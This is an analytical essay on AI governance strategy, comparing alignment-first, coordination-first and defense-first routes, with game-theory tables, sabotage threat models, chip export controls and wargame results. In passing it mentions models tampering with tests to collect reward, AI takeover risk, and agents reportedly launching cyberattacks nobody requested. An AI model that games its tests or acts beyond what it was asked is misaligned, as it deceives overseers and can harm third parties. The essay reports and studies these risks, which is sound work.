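# How pursuing one AI safety route can undermine another

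## The three routes and what it means for one to undermine another

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. AI governance is a neighboring field that works on laws, agreements and institutions. Much of the work in both fields concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the companies keep their most advanced systems in-house for months before releasing them.

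Many researchers expect AI systems far more powerful than today's, and they disagree about how the world should get through their arrival. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) names three severe risks that a plan has to deal with: AI systems with the wrong goals could take over, competition around AI could lead to war, and a small group could use AI to concentrate power in its own hands. Most plans follow one of three broad routes, or a mixture of them. On the alignment-first route, careful developers reach powerful AI early enough to make it safe before others build it unsafely. On the coordination-first route, companies or states agree to limit or slow development before it becomes too dangerous. On the defense-first route, society strengthens its protections, such as software security and disease detection, faster than threats grow.

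Pursuing one of these routes can undermine another. A country that races for the lead may lose the trust of a rival it later needs to reach an agreement with. A tool that helps a hospital find security flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them.

### Alignment first

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. One difficulty is that designers may specify the wrong objective. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that a system might recognize what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it. This problem arises in reinforcement learning, a central training method, where developers reward a model based on a score that is only a proxy for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. For instance, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests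 may learn to tamper with the tests.

Fixing this takes research, which takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show why that time matters. The model compares an actor's safety range, the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, with its capability frontier, the level it has developed or deployed so far. Deployment is safe if and only if the safety range lies above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, while general AI research raises the frontier. A developer without rivals could hold its frontier still for as long as the safety work required, but one with a rival two weeks behind would lose its lead after two weeks.

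A lead therefore gives a company time to spend on safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they provide. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months to spend on safety. US government backing might extend that to between one and three years, and strong international cooperation to about ten. An international agreement thus provides the most time for alignment, which is one reason damage to the coordination-first route can also hurt alignment.

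Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has argued for a lead at the level of countries. Its *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they tightened export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models' abilities. The paper argues mainly that democracies should set the rules for AI and that authoritarian governments should not have the best tools for repression. Its secondary argument, about safety, is that a close race pressures companies to release models without prudent checks and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, since it would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument about pressure doesn't depend on who makes it. A bigger lead gives the leader room for caution, but the leader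 may not use it, and a lead used to develop further capability does nothing for alignment.

Safety researchers have disagreed about this route for years. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four kinds of helpful intervention, but concedes that its audience often assumes such projects do more harm than good. The worry is partly about how rivals will react and partly that racing can use up the time it is meant to gain. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

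### Agreement first

An agreement would relieve the pressure to hurry by addressing its cause, which is that others are hurrying. But each side has to believe that the other is keeping its word. Theorists call the situation a trust dilemma when both sides prefer joint restraint but each will race if it doubts the other. Verification, or checking that the other party is complying, can substitute for missing trust.

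The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a deal between the United States and China in which each expects the other to cheat if it can. *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would then locate existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centers, which are easy to see. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Finally, the chips would go to licensed data centers where each country's auditors could inspect what the other is doing.

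With that in place, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend about ten years using those systems, under heavy guard, to solve alignment. The agreement is meant to buy time for this research. Plan A describes a hoped-for course of events rather than a forecast. It assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would.

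Such a deal also has a limited life. Treaties can lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in 2026. The planners estimate that the missing 1.5% of chips could give a cheater a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, it may become possible to train dangerous systems on the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could not then find them all. Stopping that improvement entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions", according to the essay. The coordination-first route requires the parties to give up some secrecy from the start. To make the agreement last, they may also have to give up some of the dispersal of power that protects people from their own governments.

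### Defense first

People who favor the defense-first route usually doubt that anyone can contain powerful AI for long. They would rather make its misuse survivable. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* calls this immunization and describes when it might work. Defenses have to improve faster than attacks, either because AI favors defenders or because defenders have more resources. AI progress has to be gradual enough for society to keep up. Good tools should also spread widely, which makes it harder for one group to monopolize them.

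Software security is one example of the possible gain. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic reports that, with access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The same model can find vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, which would also be useful to an attacker. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that little time remains to repair American defenses, because most assessments put comparable Chinese models less than a year away, if China does not have them already. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

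Defenders are numerous and scattered, from water companies and hospitals to volunteers who maintain free software, so protecting them means giving many people access to strong tools. Widening access weakens control over who has dangerous capabilities. Control weakens most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

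| Route | What it needs | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment-first | A lead over less careful developers, and time to spend on safety research | Rivals' trust, and some of the time itself if racing speeds everyone up |
| Coordination-first | Trust, or verification good enough to replace it | Secrecy around chips and data centers, and dispersed power if enforcement has to be strong |
| Defense-first | Broad access to good tools, and time to put them to use | Control over who holds dangerous capabilities |

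The routes are not always as opposed as the table suggests. A lead reduces trust, for example, but it might also make a rival more willing to negotiate. Anthropic holds that productive safety talks with China are most likely when the American advantage is large. Similarly, Plan A expects China to accept a deal partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. One step can help and harm the same route in different ways, and it takes evidence to determine which effect is larger.

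### How strategists divide the options

Other writers classify the routes differently. Katzke and Bullock argued in 2024 that people working on AI governance should state their theory of victory, a term from military strategy for a desired end state and a plausible account of how to reach it. They discussed three, which *Visions of Victory*, a reading list from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, lists as moratorium, Leviathan and defensive acceleration. A moratorium is an international ban on AI beyond some threshold. The Leviathan, named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Defensive acceleration means developing protective technologies ahead of offensive ones.

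Moratorium and defensive acceleration correspond fairly closely to the coordination-first and defense-first routes. The Leviathan has no exact counterpart. The alignment-first route could lead to one if the first developer to solve alignment used its AI to stop everybody else, but several states could also set one up by agreement. Either way, worries about concentrated power are most acute with a Leviathan.

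Delaney and colleagues divide the options more finely, into nine strategic visions. In BlueDot's summary, the visions vary by whether private companies or governments control AI development and by whether that development is centralized or spread among many actors. The researchers use their own subjective judgment to rate each vision on its feasibility and on how it fares against AI takeover, war and the concentration of power.

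Their more useful result is that some policy objectives are desirable under almost every vision, with better cybersecurity at AI developers the leading example. Stolen weights would ruin a careful developer's lead, put dangerous capability outside any agreement and arm attackers before defenders were ready. A larger American lead over China has less broad support because it looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. A government unsure which vision is right can therefore pay for cybersecurity with some confidence, but widening the lead commits it to a particular view of how the transition should go.

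Parikh considers five plans and asks what would have to be true for each to work. Besides immunization, the plans are dominance (one power gets far ahead and manages the technology for everyone), relinquishment (a pause), standardization (international rules with inspections) and coproduction (a joint international project). Several of the conditions contradict each other. Dominance works best when the leader is far ahead and keeps its algorithmic secrets, while immunization works better when AI spreads quickly. Standardization and coproduction are less likely to work if an uncooperative country has a large lead. Parikh suspects this matters for everyday policymaking, because incremental improvement is a good strategy if there are many intermediate goals that suit every plan, and Parikh is not sure there are.

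Some of these conditions are facts that nobody chooses, such as how hard alignment turns out to be. If two plans require incompatible facts, one of them rests on a false assumption. Governments and companies partly decide other conditions, such as how large a lead becomes and how widely AI spreads. In these cases, pursuing one plan can destroy a condition that another needs.

### What counts as undermining

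A step taken for one route undermines another when it lowers the other's chance of success compared with a world in which nobody takes the step and everything else starts out the same. Export controls, for example, undermine an agreement between the United States and China only if the agreement would have been more likely without them. Showing that an agreement looks unlikely with the controls in place is not enough.

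The definition is stricter than the finding about the American lead, because an objective that is less valuable under some vision may be useless there without undermining anything. A step that undermines a route also isn't necessarily a mistake. Export controls might slightly lower the chance of an agreement but greatly raise the chance of solving alignment, in which case someone who cared about the overall outcome could reasonably support them.

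Competing with another route for money or staff is different from undermining it. An engineer who leaves alignment research to build verification equipment leaves alignment research with one fewer engineer, but any two worthwhile projects compete in this way, and a bigger budget would solve the problem. One simple way to tell the two apart is to imagine that both routes had all the money and people they could use. If the harm would disappear, it came from competition; otherwise it comes from the step itself, as when a rival has seen one's new lead and drawn conclusions about one's intentions.

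Two strategists can also disagree about which route is best without undermining each other's work. For example, one can fund vaccine research while the other works on interpreting what goes on inside models, and neither hinders the other. They may disagree because they hold different views on what Delaney and colleagues call cruxes, such as the pace of AI progress or how far AI will change the balance between states.

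### Three questions to ask of each conflict

It is easy to assert that one route undermines another and harder to show it. Three questions help.

For a step on one route to undermine another, there must be a chain of cause and effect from the step to the damage, with each link stated clearly enough that evidence could count against it. For example, "Chip controls convince Chinese officials that Washington wants to contain China, and so they refuse inspections" can be checked against what officials said and did, while "Racing is bad for cooperation" is too vague to test.

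Does the mechanism operate now? Even a sound mechanism may not, if it needs a capability that no AI system has yet or an institution that nobody has founded. It may also have operated in the past and stopped.

When two safety routes conflict, it matters whether a design can secure the benefits of both and what drawbacks it would have. These can be expense, delay, weaker protection or a burden on someone who had no say. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, makes a parallel argument about regulation in presenting the essay *Radical Optionality*. It accepts that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but points to a class of policies that would make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation. Conflicts between safety routes may have similar solutions, but each solution has to be shown to work.

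The answers sort conflicts into three kinds. A conflict is unavoidable if no known design removes it, conditional if it arises only under stated conditions, and avoidable if a known design removes it with acceptable drawbacks. More than one label can apply. For example, a conflict may arise only in a crisis and then have no remedy. Which drawbacks are acceptable is a judgment, and the people who would bear them may judge differently from those who would not.

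A school principal who chains the side doors shut after a break-in keeps intruders out but undermines fire safety, because the chains also stop pupils from escaping through those doors. More money for both security and fire safety would not solve this while the chains stayed on, so the problem is not competition for a budget.

The chains are dangerous only when people are inside the building. A caretaker could resolve the conflict by removing them every morning, but would have to remember every time. A push bar is more reliable because it keeps the door locked from the outside and lets anyone inside open it by leaning on the bar. The school has to buy and maintain the hardware, but most people would accept that cost, so the conflict between keeping intruders out and letting pupils escape is largely avoidable.

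A pupil can still push the bar and let a stranger in, and no door that lets everyone inside leave freely can prevent this. An alarm would only make it more likely that somebody notices. The remaining problem is far smaller than the one the chains created.

The school can also buy a push bar today, whereas AI policy often has no ready-made remedy. The monitoring equipment that Plan A relies on would take another one to two years to make ready, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Until someone has built and tested a remedy, the conflict it is supposed to remove is still there, and the remedy may turn out to be weaker or more expensive than its designers expect.

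## Racing to solve alignment first and rivals' trust

A company or country that hopes to solve alignment before less careful rivals build powerful AI has to stay ahead of them. This arguably makes an agreement to limit AI harder to reach, even if both sides would prefer one. The rivals will notice the effort to stay ahead, but they cannot tell whether its purpose is safety or dominance. If they fear dominance, they may speed up their own work or prepare to sabotage the leader's.

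### What rivals can tell about a lead

Safety-minded developers almost certainly seek a lead in AI. Anthropic has argued for an American lead partly on safety grounds, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made a military case. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an essay in which he calls for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". American officials have been blunter about wanting to win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official trying to work out why Americans want to be ahead can find evidence of both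 safety and military motives, sometimes in the same person's statements.

Political scientists call the resulting problem a security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer, and another, unsure what the steps are for, feels less safe and responds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organization RAND, Sarah Kreps writes that AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Companies also do much of the leading work, and their plans may differ from their government's.

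Knowing the leader's motive might not reassure rivals much. Suppose a rival believed that an American project was sincerely about safety. If the project produced superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and its developers kept control of it, the rival's independence would still depend on the goodwill of those developers and whoever replaced them. Rivals can therefore fear what a leader could do even if they can read its motives. Better evidence of good intentions would solve only part of the problem, and rivals may also want limits on how the leader can use its lead.

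### Whether rivals race or prepare sabotage

The evidence that rivals respond by racing is weaker. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued in mid-2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many frontier models had openly published weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the two wrote with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, found that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a moratorium have pointed to Alibaba as a sign to the contrary, because the Chinese company's head announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is little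 evidence of what the Chinese state intends.

If China is not racing, American racing could still end some of its restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by convincing the other side that it has to race too. But American politicians and companies have talked about winning for years, and by these researchers' account China has not yet followed. Talk and commercial competition therefore don't seem to be enough to start a race between states, though a government project aimed at superintelligence might be. Katzke and Futerman noted in late 2024 that American policy still sought a general technological advantage, which they consider much less dangerous.

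In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, rivals would sabotage its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first. Rivals might begin with espionage, then have hackers or insiders covertly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

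Hendrycks and colleagues think a leader would find sabotage very hard to prevent. No country can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, in which a state must expect sabotage if any capable rival thinks its project is too dangerous, either because the project might succeed or because its developers might lose control.

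If they are right, racing would hurt the alignment-first route as well as the prospects for agreement, since rivals would attack the leading project just as its lead became valuable. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar dilemma: if spies can get into the leading project, its lead shrinks, but keeping them out gives rivals more reason to attack. They see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have grasped how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. It might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project of that size. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

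There are several reasons to doubt the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues' main precedent is Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, which are different targets from data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage cannot stop algorithms and chips from improving, so it would delay advanced AI at best. They add that AI may make large projects much harder to hack, which would leave missiles as the only threat. One mistaken belief about what a rival was training could then start a war. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, doubts that AGI would let any country safely disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, the strongest reason for sabotage disappears. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could provoke an attack.

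Preparations for sabotage might help negotiators. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies to judge whether a project is dangerous. They have little faith in agreements that are not backed by force.

### The trust dilemma

Whether racing prevents an agreement depends on what each side wants. People who think a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A race is then the only stable outcome, although both sides would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the choice about superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, because each side would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. In a trust dilemma, joint restraint is also a stable outcome.

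One argument against racing starts, for the sake of discussion, from the assumptions that lead people to favor it: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. An AI that could defeat any military would be disastrous if its developers lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of every rival system, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Rivals might attack before it was finished. Even if the project went as planned, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions. The larger these dangers are, the less a state gains by racing on its own.

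Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table uses invented payoffs for one country to illustrate how trust affects that decision. The other country faces the same choice.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country shows restraint. The average payoff is then 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

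Suppose this country thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will hold back. Then the other country's leading developer announces that it is pulling ahead for the sake of safety, and the estimate falls to 60%. Holding back is no longer this country's better choice, so the two countries race, although both would still prefer not to. A loss of trust destroys an agreement only when it takes one side's estimate below the threshold. A fall from 95% to 80% would have left the estimate above it, and at 50% there would already have been too little trust for an agreement.

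Verification can lower the threshold. If inspectors catch cheating early enough for the restrained country to start catching up, restraining alone may yield 1 instead of 0. Restraint then yields 1 + 3*p* on average, and the threshold falls to 1/2. An estimate of 60% would now be enough for the agreement to survive the announcement. Inspections can also raise the estimate, though they may expose other military secrets.

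If racing alone pays 5 and the other numbers stay as in the table, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even a country certain of the other's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. No level of trust is enough to produce an agreement, so racing cannot ruin one by reducing trust. An agreement would need penalties. A penalty that cut the payoff of racing alone from 5 to 3 would restore the trust dilemma and its threshold of 2/3. A credible threat of sabotage could have the same effect, which may be why Hendrycks and colleagues expect something so hostile to bring stability.

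Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic numbers: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side restrains is above one in nine, which fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect. In another of their examples, a state cares only about its own survival. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put the Chinese risk at 5%, it would hold back.

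Nobody knows the real payoffs, so governments will act on their own estimates. They disagree mainly about how good it would be to race alone and win. A government that expects to control its AI and avoid an attack will rate this highly, and may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival is not. In that case, trusting its rival would not lead it to accept an agreement, even if the rival wanted one.

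### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against everyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They change these numbers as their argument proceeds, though they warn that only the order of the payoffs matters.

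The paper first lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Besides takeover by misaligned AI, it lists four possible catastrophes: someone misuses AI to seize power, a country starts a war to stop its rival's project, a series of smaller disruptions makes society collapse, or people gradually hand control to AI systems because competitors are doing so. Solving alignment deals directly with takeover but not with the other four. Preventing those depends heavily on laws, negotiations and institutions, which take time. Racing leaves less time for them and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

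Nuclear weapons are their main example. AI might help a country find the missiles and submarines its rival relies on to retaliate. Even the belief that a country could do this might be dangerous, because its rivals would have to take ambiguous warnings of an attack more seriously. Faster military decisions would also leave less time for a call on a hotline.

Next they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. A country slightly ahead might have only slightly better weapons, and a decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead. Rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing model weights. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the most determined operations by powerful states.

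After these two changes, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the other side does. Its payoff is the same if the other side holds back (3 either way) and higher if the other side races (1 rather than 0). The trust dilemma arises only with the last change, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this by the benefits of cooperation, including shared safety research, common testing standards and a lower risk of war. Those benefits are plausible, but the countries get them only if cooperation works, and the paper leaves open how likely that is. Its case against racing is therefore strong if a workable agreement is achievable and considerably weaker otherwise.

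They also take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic because one country's restraint affects what the other does. This is a reasonable description of most rivalries, but a government deciding whether to hold back still has to estimate how large that effect is.

### A lead as bargaining leverage

Supporters of the alignment-first route, including Anthropic, reply that a lead makes an agreement easier to reach. They argue that the leader can pause for a while without falling behind, and that a country that is losing has good reason to accept a deal that stops the gap from widening.

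A game model by Roussel and colleagues, including Dung, supports part of this. In the model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on how far ahead a state is, how much the winner gains, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be and how uncertain everyone is about whether anyone can build one. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race, because cutting a few corners could decide who wins. A state well ahead can be better off pausing even if its rival races.

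In what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to stay ahead, while its rival keeps racing because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. The model therefore explains why a leader might offer a pause, but doesn't show that its rival would accept. Both will pause reliably only if each considers losing control of AI bad enough.

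How the leader gained its lead also affects the chances of a pause. In the model, a larger gap between the states can make the leader more willing to pause. But hostility between them adds to the prize for winning, and a larger prize makes a joint pause harder to sustain. Better research might widen the gap without adding much hostility. Openly trying to hold a rival back could both widen the gap and add hostility, and the model cannot show which effect would be larger in practice.

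A leading state with leverage also has to make a promise that its rival can believe. It might offer to respect the rival's independence after building superintelligence, but by then the rival could do little if the leader changed its mind. The rival therefore has reason to ask for inspections or limits while it can still enforce them. A leader that keeps racing to gain more leverage may run out of time to grant them.

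### Whether faster development could add stability

Kreps questions the assumption that speed is dangerous. She thinks the greatest risk comes from a long period before AGI in which states know that something transformative is coming but cannot judge how far their rivals have got. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She argues that a quicker and more visible transition would shorten the dangerous period.

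She also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstandings. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, including how the other side might interpret them. Even with separate systems, governments that used similar methods and formats might produce forecasts similar enough to give diplomats a common starting point.

The argument depends on transparency. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. But she concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and that China might prefer secrecy. If racing makes countries more secretive, it removes the condition under which she thinks speed would help. Her case supports fast development with disclosure, and trying to win does not by itself lead a country to disclose.

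Her timetable matters as well. She places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, who makes the opposite case in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The more accurate his forecast is, the less there is to gain from shortening the uncertain period further.

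Brundage argues that competition is already making companies cut corners. Around 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had a few days to a few weeks to test one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Better testing methods may explain some of the speedup, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with problems they knew about or could easily have found.

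### The Intelligence Rising games

No race to superintelligence has been completed, so researchers have tried acting them out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours, and reported on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Players form four teams, usually representing the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. Every team picks up to two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI technologies. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and may keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually determines whether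 it is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

Most games ended badly or were decided by luck. Companies almost always raced when research was public, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly usually had at least one defector. Outcomes tended to be better when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification, or when they paused before reaching AGI.

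The facilitators observed that strong safety work often failed to prevent a bad ending. States that were behind started conflicts because they feared living permanently under a rival's values, even when the rival's AI was probably safe. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement in which each side guarantees the other's autonomy. This supports the view that rivals worry about a leader's power as well as its carelessness. The facilitators also found that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although they offered that choice in almost every game. This finding is harder than the first to attribute to inexperienced players, because at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expertise in AI, and many players already took AI's dangers seriously.

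Role-play can show how a conflict might unfold, which incentives people notice once they have a side to defend, and which moves a two-choice model leaves out, such as stealing the leader's weights on the last turn. It cannot show how likely a real government is to make those moves, because a player who gambles with humanity's survival risks only losing a game. The rules also rewarded teams for winning, AI progressed quickly by design, and facilitators secretly asked each party to a treaty whether it wanted to defect. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the Chinese team's behavior mainly reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders.

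The findings are also uncertain because they come from the recollections of three facilitators, who designed the game and helped write the paper. The facilitators had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns with words like "often" instead of counts. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that runners-up turn to military conflict, but the games only partly support that claim. There was no comparison group in which the leading team held back, so the games cannot show how many attacks the pursuit of a lead caused. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning players to games that differ only in whether the leader accepts inspections or guarantees its rival's autonomy, and counting how often the runner-up attacks.

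## Chip export controls and agreement with China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are the clearest case of a government trying to stay ahead in AI by holding a rival back. The US government has publicly loosened and tightened them, so they offer some evidence on whether pursuing a lead makes an agreement with China harder to reach.

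### What denying chips achieves

Developers need huge numbers of chips to train a frontier model, and more to run the experiments behind the next one. Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack considers this the main American advantage, more important than a research lead of a few months. The advantage should become more useful as AI systems take over research, because spare chips can then run additional AI researchers.

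Controls that preserve this ratio protect the time the alignment-first route needs. Parrack concludes that the United States probably has room to slow down for safety work, but Parrack has to address the objection that the controls might fail during the slowdown.

Controls may also limit how many companies reach the frontier. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models and that China now had one such company, DeepSeek. He thought DeepSeek's ability to keep up depended on how many chips it could get. With fewer developers, dangerous capabilities can spread from fewer places, which helps the defense-first route by lengthening the adaptation buffer. So far the effect looks modest. By some measures Chinese models are now as capable as American ones, and they are often cheaper, according to The New Indian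 Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Chip export controls could damage the coordination-first route. AI chips are useful across a whole economy, so a country that withholds them from a rival for safety reasons also holds back the rival's industry and science. Some Americans want this effect. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) recommended policies to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the scientific and manufacturing fields that AI could transform. The rules have also broadened. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, describes how Washington extended its trade blacklist to Chinese companies throughout the semiconductor supply chain. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the aim is to contain China and that safety is a pretext.

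### A purpose nobody settled

American officials have never agreed on what the controls are for, according to Helen Toner, who heads CSET, a Washington think tank on technology and security. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, she said she thinks this is partly because hostility to China was among the few things American politicians could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support without a clear goal or any way to tell whether it was working. By her account, the stated purpose changed at least twice.

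| Stated purpose | How well chip controls fit it | What could bring the controls to an end |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing military use and human rights abuses | Poorly, because drones carry much smaller chips and facial recognition does not need a giant data center | A change in how China's army and police behave |
| Preventing China from building very advanced AI | Well, because such systems need large collections of the best chips | Limits on advanced AI that inspectors can check |
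| Winning a larger share of the chip market | Badly, because controls reduce American sales | Nothing from China, since America gains by selling |

The last column is an inference from Toner's account, and it shows why confusion about the controls' purpose matters to an agreement. China could offer limits on AI in exchange for chips if the controls exist to prevent dangerous AI, but it has nothing to offer if they exist to keep China weak. Chinese officials hear all of these purposes, sometimes from the same administration, and cannot tell which one they would be negotiating about. They therefore have a reason to be cautious and assume the most hostile one.

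But Toner doubts the controls did much additional damage to trust. By 2015 at the latest, she says, Beijing assumed that the United States would try to cut it off and that China had to build its own chip industry. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term seemed to confirm that assumption. When the chip controls came, China retaliated less than some people had feared.

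Toner separates the chips from the machines that make them. The most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, so China cannot easily replace them, and withholding them keeps China dependent on American chips. She thinks withholding the machines antagonized Beijing very little, while the effect of withholding the chips is more debatable. Her judgment deserves some caution because CSET's research helped make the case for controlling the machines. But if she is right about the timing, the controls cannot have caused most of China's distrust, although they may have stopped it from fading.

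### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. He changed his position on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

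His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it much as employees do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

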